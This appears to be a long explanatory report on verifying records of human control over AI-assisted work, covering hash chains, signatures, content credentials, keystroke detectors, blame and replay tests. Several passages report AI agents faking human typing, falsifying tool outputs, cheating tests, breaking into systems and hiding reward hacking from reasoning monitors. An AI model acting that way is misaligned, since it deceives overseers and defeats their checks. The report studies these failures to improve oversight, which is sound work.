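Certification marks for human work make the opposite claim but also rely on the author's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. To use the logo, an author declares that a human wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and accepts a licence. The Guild does not inspect her drafts. Lying would break the licence, which gives her a reason to be honest, but someone would have to discover the lie before the licence could be enforced. The mark is also no help to a writer who used AI heavily and controlled it closely, because it certifies only text written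 by a human.

### Changing entry 2

Computers can detect whether anyone has altered a statement, but not whether the statement is true. The basic tool is a hash, the kind of fingerprint JFrog's scheme stores for each session log. Changing a single comma in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

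If a company hashed each log entry separately, it could still remove an entry without leaving a gap. In a chain of hashes, each entry therefore also contains the hash of the entry before it. Real hash functions are too complicated to work by hand, so suppose that a much simpler one multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The log of a refund agent might then look like this:

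| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada limits refunds to €40 | 00 | 0 × 7 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2. The agent refunds €75 | 40 | 40 × 7 + 75 = 355 | 55 |
| 3. Ada stops the agent after 60 seconds | 55 | 55 × 7 + 60 = 445 | 45 |

Suppose the company changes €75 to €25 to hide that the agent exceeded Ada's limit. The hash of entry 2 is now 05, because 40 × 7 + 25 = 305. Entry 3 still gives the previous hash as 55, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

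However, the company holds the whole log, so it can write 05 into entry 3 and recalculate the hash as 5 × 7 + 60 = 95. The chain is then consistent again and contains no sign of tampering, though it now ends in 95 instead of 45. An auditor who received the number 45 on the day would notice the change, but without her the company could rebuild the chain at any time.

A stronger hash function would not solve this problem, since a computer can recalculate a long chain quickly. But it would prevent the company from substituting a different record with the same hash. In the simple version, refunds of €175 and €75 have the same hash, so the company could swap one for the other without affecting entry 3. With SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find such a substitute.

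A company that sends its latest hash to the auditor every evening can still rewrite the day's entries until then. Once a day is probably not often enough for an agent that makes hundreds of payments an hour.

### Keys and clocks

People use digital signatures to identify who made a record, which a hash alone can't do. A signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps one key private and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who may need to check her signature. Her software computes the record's hash and combines it with her private key to produce the signature. Another person can then use the public key to check the signature against the record. The check fails if anyone has changed the record since she signed it.

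A successful signature check shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed the record. If Ada's agent can use her key, it can sign as Ada, just as an agent with her password can pay an invoice as Ada.

The date inside a signed record is less reliable, because it usually comes from the signer's computer, whose clock she can set back. To get a more reliable date, she can send the record's hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service doesn't receive the record itself, but its signature is evidence that the hash existed at that time.

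| Layer | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the one whose hash the verifier already had | Who made the record, and when |
| Chain of hashes, with the latest lodged elsewhere | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since then | Whether the log left anything out to begin with |
| Digital signature | The record is unchanged since someone signed it with this key | Whether the key's owner did so herself, and whether she read it |
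| Outside timestamp | The record existed by this date | How much older it is, and whether its maker prepared other versions |

None of these layers shows that a record is true or complete. If the company had written €25 in entry 2 from the start, the chain would have protected the false figure. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, where a valid signature does not establish that the signed claims are true or include every relevant fact. They add that the signature can expose an edit but can't prevent someone from deleting the whole record.

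### Who signs for the reviewer?

Their scheme uses in-toto, an open format for signed statements about how software was made. An in-toto statement has three main parts. The subject is what the statement is about, such as a program, identified by its hash. The predicate type is the kind of claim being made, and the predicate is the claim itself. For example, a company's build server might sign a statement that it built a certain program from a certain version of the source code.

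Before installing the program, a customer can check the signature against the key she expects for that server. She can also compute the hash of the file she received and compare it with the hash in the statement's subject field. If someone has replaced the program since the server built it, the hashes will differ. She can then compare the statement's claims with her own rules, such as a list of approved tools. This protects well against a swapped file because the server that signed the statement also did the work it describes.

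When software signs a statement about human review, the signature does not show that the named reviewer had any part in the statement. In JFrog's example, the predicate lists Ada as the reviewer, but the statement lists its own creator as "agent-runtime-tool", the software attached to the agent. That software signed a claim about Ada, who may never have seen it. The signature does show that nobody has since replaced her name with another.

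Ada would do better to sign her own approval with a key that neither the agent nor its software can reach. She could sign the hash of the changed code together with the hash of what her approval screen displayed. This need not be expensive, since Kainan and Hershman describe a service called Sigstore that links short-lived keys to accounts people already have and records the signatures in a public log. Her signature would rule out that the software had generated the approval without her, but she could still sign without reading.

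### Cameras that sign pictures

Content credentials apply the same idea to pictures, sound and video. They are signed metadata, usually in a format called C2PA after the industry coalition that developed it. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and assertions about it, such as that a camera took the picture, that an AI model generated it or that someone cropped it. When another program edits the picture, it can add its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one.

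The signing key usually belongs to the device or the software company, not the user. A certificate links the key to its holder. To verify a credential, a program checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts and has not been revoked, and that the hash still matches the picture. It does not check whether the credential's assertions are true.

A valid signature can be attached to a false record of a picture's history. Nikon's Z6III camera could sign pictures with content credentials. In September 2025, a photographer discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture built from an image taken by another camera that had no credentials. The Z6III and its key were genuine, and the hash matched, but the credential recorded the wrong origin for the picture. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. That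 was the right response, but it also invalidated the credentials of photographers who had used the feature honestly.

A manifest can also mislead by leaving something out. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) cites an analysis showing that a valid manifest can fail to disclose that a picture is AI-generated, even when the picture contains a watermark identifying it as such. Comparing the two would expose the omission. The EU's Code of Practice makes this comparison easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers who sign the code must put both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark in pictures, sound and video that people share online. Plain text in a chat can't hold metadata, and the code requires no watermark in text of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), so many of an agent's messages will carry neither.

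Even an accurate credential can lead someone to believe more than it proves. Ren gave five AI systems a portrait of a real person (Ren) and asked whether a company could use it in an advertisement. The instructions allowed this only with the person's valid permission, and the file contained no record of permission. The systems approved the request in none of 29 runs when they had no information about the picture's origin. They approved it in 5 of 30 runs when Ren added a note describing the origin and reporting a valid signature, and in 8 of 30 when the note also named the company as the copyright holder.

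All 13 mistakes involved a portrait that AI had generated from Ren's photograph. This was a small pilot with one person's face, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. But the systems treated evidence of a file's origin as if it showed whether the person had agreed, and a busy manager could easily make a similar mistake. She may take "signature valid" beside an approval to mean that someone reviewed the work.

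### Fixing a record before revealing it

A hash can also fix the content of a record while keeping it secret. Suppose Ada writes down her limits for the refund agent one morning and sends only the note's hash to a timestamping service. If a customer sues a year later, she can produce the note, and anyone can compute its hash and confirm that this exact text existed before the agent started work. The chemist who drew a compound in her notebook on Monday could do the same with a scan of the page. The timestamp would date the drawing more reliably than a colleague's memory, though it couldn't show whose idea it was.

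Someone may be able to guess a short note from its hash. If Ada's note is "Refund at most €40" and a competitor knows everything but the amount, it can hash the sentence with every plausible amount until one hash matches hers. To prevent this, Ada should add a long random number to the note before hashing it, and keep the number so that she can reveal both together.

The method would have partly addressed Jason Allen's worry about giving away his prompts. In 2022 he could have lodged a hash of the full sequence of prompts and images, and kept the files private until the dispute required them. The hash would then have proved that he had not edited the sequence for the examiner. He would still have had to disclose the sequence, because an examiner can't judge from a hash whether his prompts determined the picture.

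Binkyte and colleagues used hashes in a similar way in a demonstration of AI-assisted academic writing. They replaced transcripts and times with hashes so that peer reviewers could examine the workflow without learning who wrote the paper. A summary card includes the hash of the material they fed into the model and a statement that they verified all interpretations, claims and references. If they later release the material, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the same, but the hash doesn't support the statement about verification, which would need its own evidence, such as dated notes on each reference.

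A company can also add a random number to each log entry, hash each entry separately, and build its chain from those hashes. It can then show a customer the one entry that concerns her without revealing other customers' data, and she can check that the entry belongs to the chain the company gave an auditor. She can also count the entries the company withheld, though she can't tell whether they would help her.

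Lodging a hash costs almost nothing, so a supervisor could write ten different predictions of what her agent will do, lodge a timestamped hash of each before the run, and later reveal only the prediction that came true. Each timestamp would be genuine. A court should therefore ask for a complete list of the hashes she lodged for that run, preferably from a service that numbers each customer's submissions.

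## How can records of human control be gamed?

Records of human control can mislead in at least six ways, most of which don't require a false entry. For example, a supervisor who files ten predictions and reveals only the one that came true hasn't forged anything, but she misleads people about what she knew. These problems need different checks, because a check that exposes a forged draft won't reveal that a genuine signature came from someone who had no power to refuse.

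### Typing without writing

A person can write drafts after finishing the final version, or generate them with software, to make it look as if the text developed over time. An AI agent that can operate a browser can also type an essay into an editor, so that the revision history shows the text growing as if a person were writing it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLY*, tested whether a program can tell typing by software from typing by a person. HUMANLY is a writing platform that records what a writer types, deletes and pastes, and what they ask its built-in AI assistant. It then issues a signed certificate with a replay of the session. One of its detectors uses keystroke rhythm and editing patterns to estimate the likelihood that software did the typing.

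In the test, people recruited online and an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.5 did the same writing task from an English-language exam. They had 20 minutes to write between 1,000 and 2,000 characters. The agent's instructions were either direct or designed to make it act like a human. Zhu and colleagues collected 20 submissions each from people and the agent, but could use only 17 of the human ones. They also asked three general-purpose language models to judge the activity logs.

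| Judge | Agent sessions caught, out of 20 | People wrongly flagged, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANLY's detector | 17 (85%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 (90%) | 1 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 (60%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 (15%) | 0 |

The detector did well, but 17 people are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in ten would have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none of the 17. A determined cheat could also prepare more carefully than the agent in this test.

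The detector estimates only whether a person pressed the keys. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can retype AI text, in which case the typing is human. HUMANLY records when the writer leaves its page, but not what she looks at while she is away or on a phone beside her keyboard. People probably rearrange text less when copying than when composing, but the test didn't include any human copyists.

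An outside date, such as the date on an email to a client, is a better check on drafts that someone produced afterwards, but it can't expose a false history that someone prepared before then.

### Many steps, few decisions

A long record can look like evidence of control even if most of its steps changed nothing important. Nothing suggests that Jason Allen padded his count of 624 prompts. But after Kent Keirsey registered a picture with about 35 edits, some applicants may be tempted to make a similar number, even if their pictures don't need them.

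A reviewer can check for gaming by comparing the work before and after each step. Suppose an analyst makes 40 changes to an AI-written report, and 36 of them adjust the spacing or replace a word with a synonym. Her claim to have controlled the report depends on the other four.

Software can measure how much each step changed the work, but it can't reliably judge which changes matter. Changing "the tenant may sublet" to "the tenant may not sublet" adds one word and reverses the rule, while a colour filter alters every pixel of a picture and may leave the composition as it was. Someone who understands the work has to judge the changes, and even they may need the whole session, including the instructions that led to a mistake, to tell a real correction from a staged one.

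### The name that takes the blame

A record may name a person who approved an AI system's output but lacked the time, knowledge or power to refuse it. Readers tend to assume that she could have refused. Such ceremonial approval can make a company look careful and shift the blame to her if something goes wrong.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies how, after an accident, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

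One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened correctly but then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

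Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the fatal mistake. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and other people had designed a control room that hid information the operators needed.

An accurate log can make it easier to blame someone who had little control. Suppose Ada has forty seconds to review each batch of an AI agent's payments, and she approves one that includes a fraudulent invoice. The log will include her name and the time of her approval, but not the name of the manager who set the time limit. The manager may not have planned for Ada to take the blame. Elish notes that people can become "crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system's failures, by accident.

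To help judge whether Ada's approval was ceremonial, an investigator can look at her permissions, workload and screen records, whether she caught seeded errors, and what happened to colleagues who refused. These checks can miss informal pressure. If her manager remarks at lunch that refusals are holding everyone up, her permissions stay the same, but she will probably refuse less often. Companies should record who set the workload and time limit, as well as who approved the batch, so that an investigator can find the people who shaped the decision.

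### Reasons that came later

Written reasons used to be moderately good evidence that someone had thought about a case, because writing them took effort and some knowledge of the file. A language model can now produce them in seconds. If a driver challenges the closure of his account, the company can have a model draft careful reasons from the case file, weeks after an employee closed the account with a click. Those reasons may justify the decision, but they don't show why the employee made it.

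Dates can expose reasons added after the account closed, if the log records when each happened. An investigator can also compare the reasons with the documents that the employee opened. If the reasons rely on a trip record that she never opened, they probably aren't hers.

An employee can defeat both checks by having the model draft her reasons just before she clicks and by opening every document without reading it. A fact from outside the file is harder to fake if she writes that the driver told her about it by phone, because he can confirm whether she called.

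An AI system's own explanation has a similar weakness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other programs to scan it for signs of bad behaviour. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that this monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The monitor then has no independent evidence to contradict an innocent explanation. Comparing the reasoning with the model's actions helps if the actions themselves look suspicious.

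### Work outside the record

A detailed log can give the impression that nothing important happened elsewhere. HUMANLY's certificates cover only what a writer does on the platform, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could develop a text with another AI system for three hours and then spend 20 minutes in the recorded editor. A log can also understate human control, because it doesn't record the decisions people make on paper, on walks and in conversation before they use the program.

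With agents, the control itself may be missing. Kainan and Hershman point out that many of a company's safeguards run inside the software that connects the model to its tools. If a session never loads the company's rules, or the logging program misses a refusal, the agent can still produce a commit, and no one can tell from the commit whether the rules were in force.

One check is to look for results that the log can't account for. HUMANLY flags text from a source it didn't track, text that accumulates unusually fast, and frequent exits from its page. Another check is to compare the log with a system that every result must pass through, such as a mail server. If the server sent 50 emails and the agent's log contains 47, the three missing from the log need an explanation.

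These checks can find text and actions that are missing from the log, but not decisions. If a consultant tells Ada over the phone which design to choose and she then enters the choice, the log will be the same as if she had worked it out herself. The checks can also raise suspicion about innocent people, since a writer who pastes in a paragraph from her own notes will look much like one who pastes from a chatbot.

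### When the AI system keeps the log

An AI system that describes its own work decides what to include, yet people may trust its log more than a person's because software has no career to protect. At the Idaho National Laboratory, AI-written summaries obscured some of the agents' decisions, and a reviewer who read only those summaries could not have noticed what was missing.

Bhave and colleagues suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts in its summaries. But they also found that agents neglected written instructions during long sessions, so they prefer to have a small program outside the agent's control copy the raw log automatically whenever someone submits a change. The raw log is the evidence, though a summary can help readers navigate a long one.

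Even a raw log can be false if the agent can affect what goes into it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reviewed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents cheated on tests and broke into another company's systems. It found that more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had deliberately falsified.

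The best check on an agent's records is a second source that the agent can't influence, such as the payment company's record of a refund. No such source exists for an agent's choice between two designs.

### What happens when the record earns the reward

A record is more reliable if its maker gains nothing from what it contains. Once people or programs are rewarded for a good record, they can improve the record without improving the work, and this is often easier than doing the work better.

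During training, an AI model receives a score for each solution, and it may learn to raise that score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Models often mention these shortcuts in their written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analysed a small training run that also penalised shortcuts in the reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used 61 per cent fewer terms related to hacking, but features associated with hacking had become 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

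If those features are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, it took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end of the run as at the start. In a comparable run that didn't put this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google's result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, but it fits earlier work. Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* describes an OpenAI paper in which models under enough of this pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, while continuing to hack.

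Developers can create this pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that Anthropic might then see a model misbehave and wrongly conclude from its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that the misbehaviour wasn't intentional. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on this reasoning in its own risk assessments, which limits the damage.

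Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent an extra reward of g, a monitor detects the violation with probability q, and the penalty is L. Breaking the rule then pays on average if:

g > q·L

Suppose an agent gains 10 points each time it breaks a rule and loses 50 each time a monitor catches it. If the monitor detects half of all violations, the expected penalty is 25 points per violation, so the agent scores higher by obeying. But if the agent learns to hide its violations so well that the monitor detects only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 5 points and the agent scores higher by breaking the rule. Training that rewards the agent for its total score can therefore teach it to hide violations instead of avoiding them.

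Baum argues that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning directly, so leaving it out of the score only reduces the problem. In the study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. A log of an agent's reasoning is therefore likely to become weaker evidence over time.

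Human reviewers respond to incentives too. A company that pays them for each comment will get more comments, many of them trivial. If it disciplines supervisors whose logs show that they stopped an agent too late, some will find ways to keep late stops out of the logs. It would do better to judge reviewers and supervisors by the errors they catch and use the logs mainly to understand what went wrong.

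Better records should improve an applicant's chances, but courts and registries can avoid rewarding the mere number of edits. If examiners explain that an edit counts when it visibly does what the artist wanted, she has to make edits that affect the picture, which is much closer to what copyright law is meant to reward.

### A fine of $2,500

The same inequality helps explain why penalties for false statements to the Copyright Office rarely deter anyone who is willing to lie. Under section 506(e) of the US Copyright Act, a person who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in an application faces a fine of up to $2,500. The Office asks few applicants for evidence. Even if it checked one application in a hundred, exposed every lie among them and always secured the maximum fine, a liar's expected fine would be $25.

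A more serious risk is that the registration will fail in a lawsuit. Lundstrum writes on the legal site JD Supra that, under section 411(b), an inaccuracy can invalidate a registration only if the applicant included the information "with knowledge that it was inaccurate" and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, would have refused registration had she known about it.

The US Supreme Court interpreted the first condition generously in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered several designs as one publication, although H&M said that some had been available only to certain customers. As Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P* explains, the Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an inaccuracy just as a mistake about the facts can. Weintraub's *Is that bird a cardinal or a scarlet tanager* (2022)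 notes that judges need not believe an applicant who claims to have made such a mistake, and can consider how serious the error was, how complicated the rule is and how much experience the applicant has with copyright.

This seems a fair rule for AI-assisted work. An artist who didn't know she had to disclose AI material might keep her registration, while a publisher that files hundreds of applications a year would struggle to plead ignorance. An applicant who claimed to have painted a generated sky by hand couldn't blame a misunderstanding of the law. But her opponent would still have to show what she knew, which could be difficult if she had kept no files.

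The process can also be slow. When a party alleges that an applicant knowingly gave false information, the court must ask the Register whether she would have refused registration had she known. In a 2020 case about a builder's twenty-page brochure, the court asked in January 2026 and received an answer in March, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026).

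If nobody sues, a false copyright registration will probably remain in place. *Cancelling Copyrights* (Lauriat and Brauneis, 2026) explains that examiners check whether a claim is consistent with the copy of the work that the applicant deposited, but not whether it is true. It also explains that US courts can cancel patents and trademark registrations but not copyright registrations, and that outsiders have no formal procedure for challenging one at the Copyright Office. Only the Register of Copyrights can cancel one, and she seldom does. An article on the legal site Mondaq adds that the Office "does not invite" requests for cancellation. The cancellation of *Zarya of the Dawn*'s first registration was therefore unusual.

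More checks would help more than a much larger fine. If only one lie in a thousand is discovered, a $100,000 fine costs the average liar $100. A fine that large might also frighten honest applicants who aren't sure how to describe their use of AI. Most people presumably tell the truth because they think they should, without making this calculation. The penalties still matter to a company that expects to sue over its pictures, because it expects its files to be examined in the lawsuit.

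### Honest people without records

Stricter demands for records make lying harder, but they also exclude honest people who never expected to need records, perhaps including Feng, the chair designer. Someone planning a fraud can prepare a complete file in advance, so denying credit to anyone without records can hurt careless people more than dishonest ones.

The harm is also uneven. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that AI-text detectors can misclassify the work of non-native English speakers. A student who writes in her second language may therefore have the most to gain from a record of her typing. But in a separate user study, some writers felt uneasy about such detailed recording. The 30 writers in that study rated HUMANLY 3.7 out of 5 on questions about matters such as trust and fairness, while the 30 people who checked the certificates rated it 4.4.

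When cheating is rare, even a detector with a small false alarm rate can flag more honest students than cheats. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students have an agent type their essays. A detector that catches 85 per cent of them will flag 17, but if it also flags 2 per cent of the other 980, it will flag about 20 honest students. HUMANLY's test was far too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues say that schools should use the certificates to help a person review the work, not as an automatic verdict. Their detector returns an inconclusive result when it has too little data.

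How much a missing record should count against someone depends on who could have kept it and how much harm a mistake would do. A student accused of cheating may lose her degree, so if nobody told her to record her work, a missing record should count very little against her. She should be able to rely on other evidence, such as handwritten notes or messages to a friend about the essay. An artist who can't register a picture usually loses less, and she can still submit better evidence when she asks the Copyright Office to reconsider. A school or registry can reduce these mistakes by announcing in advance which records it wants, although this will also help people who intend to fake them.

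## Can control be tested instead of read from records?

An examiner who doubts a record can sometimes run the AI system again and see whether it produces the same output. A match suggests that the record is genuine. To find out whether the person had control, the examiner has to change something, such as an instruction, and see whether the output changes as the person intended. With an agent, the examiner can also test the supervisor, for example by asking without warning for a run to be stopped.

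### Running the system again

To regenerate a text exactly, an examiner needs the same version of the model, the same sampling settings, the same random numbers (which the seed determines) and the complete input, including any hidden instructions and retrieved documents. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why this is enough in principle. Two runs that match in all these ways pick the same first token, or fragment of text, so they have the same input for the second token, and so on to the end.

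The model must also calculate the same probabilities each time, and hosted models often don't. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted service processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different outputs.

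Providers can fix much of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that removes the effect of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, though it can slow the service down. But a user can't make a provider offer such a mode or keep the model she used available until her case comes to court.

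A test can sometimes work without an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues check whether a provider ran the model it promised by feeding the finished text to a trusted copy of that model. They compare each token with the one the copy would have picked using the same seed. More than 98 per cent normally match, so only a larger number of mismatches is suspicious. They warn that checks which compare only the model's internal calculations prove less, because a provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and pass.

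If rerunning the recorded prompt, seed and settings produces a close match, that is good evidence that they belong to the output, as with the picture that Li regenerated for the Beijing court. The match is no evidence of control, because a person can regenerate a picture without having chosen its features. Loi also rejects reproduction as the standard for records of AI-assisted philosophy, and asks instead whether a reader can infer from the records how the work came about.

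### Replaying an agent

Agents are harder to replay because they act on a changing world. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return frozen responses. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84 per cent of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 per cent. When the problem was a trade with a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only the first recorded a call to escalate the case to a human. An examiner who compared only the decisions would have missed the difference in escalation, which is the one that matters most for oversight.

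Software can avoid such variation by playing back the recorded outputs without calling the model. Because the playback reuses the original answers, it doesn't show what the model would do if called again. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) let the examiner run chosen parts of the playback live. In one of their six examples, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. They replayed the steps before the sale from the record and ran the trading tool live with a new limit, which blocked the sale. Their examples used simulated models, but a company could use the same method to check whether a supervisor's spending limit would have stopped a disputed payment.

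Reconstructing what changed and why the process accepted it is usually enough for oversight, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sets this as the aim of replay. Reconstruction still requires orderly files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies. Replay reproduced the decisions from all 44 when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, and from none when the same files lacked that organisation.

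Two replays can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved copies of an agent's environment at 24 points, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had not included the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. An expert witness who reruns an agent twice and gets the same result should still compare that result with the original log.

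### Changing the instruction

Adding a comma to a prompt can change a picture completely, much as a new seed can, but this shows only that the person influenced the picture, not that they controlled it. An intervention test distinguishes control from influence by changing an instruction and checking whether the output changes in the specific way the person wanted. This provides the kind of variation that the tracking condition requires.

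A simple measure, offered here only as an illustration, is:

control over a feature = share of runs with the feature when the user requests it − share of runs with it when she doesn't

Suppose a user wants the cat in her picture to look left. With that request in the prompt, 18 of 20 pictures show a cat looking left. Without it, 3 of 20 do. The measure of control is the difference between the two rates, 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If she instead adds only a comma to the prompt, every picture may change, but the measure is 0 if 3 of 20 cats still look left.

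With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.75 is about 0.46 to 0.87. Before the test, the user should also name the features that matter, because otherwise she could test fifty and report only the one with the best result. The examiner should check that the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

A user may have control even when the score is zero. If she asks for a cat with two ears, she will get one in nearly every run, but she would have got one without specifying the ears. The examiner has to request a cat with one ear to find out whether she could have changed the number.

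In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), Vafa, Bentley and colleagues tested how well people can steer image generators towards a goal. They showed each participant a picture made by one of ten generators and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same generator. The generator had already made the picture, so the difficulty lay in steering it. Other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60 per cent of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Letting users choose the seed made no significant difference.

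Vafa and colleagues also rewrote participants' first prompts automatically, without using the target picture. These blind rewrites produced more than half as much improvement as people did, so much of the apparent progress came from having more tries. This supports the US Copyright Office's doubts about Jason Allen's 624 prompts, at least for generators from early 2025 or earlier. Newer generators may follow instructions better, which is a reason to test the version in dispute. *GenCtrl* (2026) similarly argues for testing whether a model is controllable instead of assuming it.

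Participants also improved more than twice as much when they steered by choosing among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts. This result is awkward for the Office because repeatedly choosing images to get closer to a fixed goal can be control, even if picking one painting in a gallery is not. Whether it counts as authorship is a separate question.

The same approach works for agents if the company can restore a session to an earlier moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should change that part and rerun the agent. Someone who only reads the finished log can't tell whether an event caused the behaviour or just came before it.

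In the invented coding log, Ada chose at 08:58 to count orders by customer account instead of by internet address. Suppose her company restores the session to that moment and lets the agent choose for itself. If it picks accounts in 19 of 20 runs, her choice probably made no difference to the result. The company should then rerun the session 20 times with the instruction to count by internet address. If the agent does so every time, Ada could have had either design, so she controlled that feature even though the agent would probably have chosen accounts without her.

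An examiner can also keep an instruction's wording and change only its source. If an agent obeys "change only the orders folder" just as readily when the sentence comes from a web page as when it comes from Ada, the agent is not responding to Ada's authority. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) provides open-source software that reruns single steps and measures how the outcomes change, though its developer validated it only on synthetic examples.

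### How much information the person supplied

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a single number for the human share of a text. Let x be what the person supplied and y the finished text. A language model can estimate p(y), the probability of producing y without x, and p(y|x), the probability of producing it with x. The less probable a text is, the more information it contains:

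I(y) = −log p(y) and I(y|x) = −log p(y|x)

The human contribution, φ, is the share of the text's information that the person's input accounts for:

φ = I(x;y) / I(y), where I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x)

For example, if the text has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ without the prompt and 1 in 2⁴⁰ with it, the text contains 100 bits of information, and 40 remain once the prompt is known. The prompt accounts for the other 60, so φ is 0.6.

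Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 source texts of each kind. Language models either polished the full text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject. As expected, φ fell as the input contained less information. Human annotators who compared 1,500 pairs agreed with the measure's ranking 95.93 per cent of the time, though the test used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86 per cent and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 per cent.

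The measure is useful against exaggerated claims. Someone who supplied only a title can't have determined most of a 500-word article. But φ measures how much information a person supplied, regardless of what they intended or understood. A student who pastes in a friend's essay and asks the AI to polish it will score high without having read it. Ada's order to stop the agent was the strongest evidence of control in her log, but it contains almost no information.

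Xie and colleagues caution against equating their measure with creativity or originality, and say that editing and selecting the output afterwards may also matter for copyright. A second version of the measure estimates the minimum human contribution from the finished text alone. Using that version in a dispute would be risky, because a person who writes a conventional business letter unaided may produce just what a model would have written.

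### Testing the supervisor

A company can test whether a supervisor can intervene by asking her to do it. At a random time in an ordinary week, an auditor could phone Ada and ask her to stop the refund agent. The log would show how long she took and whether any refunds went out afterwards. Unlike seeded errors, which test whether she notices a problem, this tests whether she can act once she knows about it.

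An unannounced rejection also tests Ada's employer. Ada could refuse one small, valid refund while the auditor watches what happens over the next few days. If the software sends the refund to another reviewer, or her manager quietly approves it, her power to refuse is weaker than her permissions suggested. The company can pay the customer after the test.

The company should hold drills for rarer emergencies, such as the agent starting to pay the wrong accounts at night. Running a drill in a copy of the system is safer, and Chawla and Koul give the same advice for live tests of destructive tools. But a stop button that works in the copy may fail in the real system, so the company should also test the real button at a quiet time.

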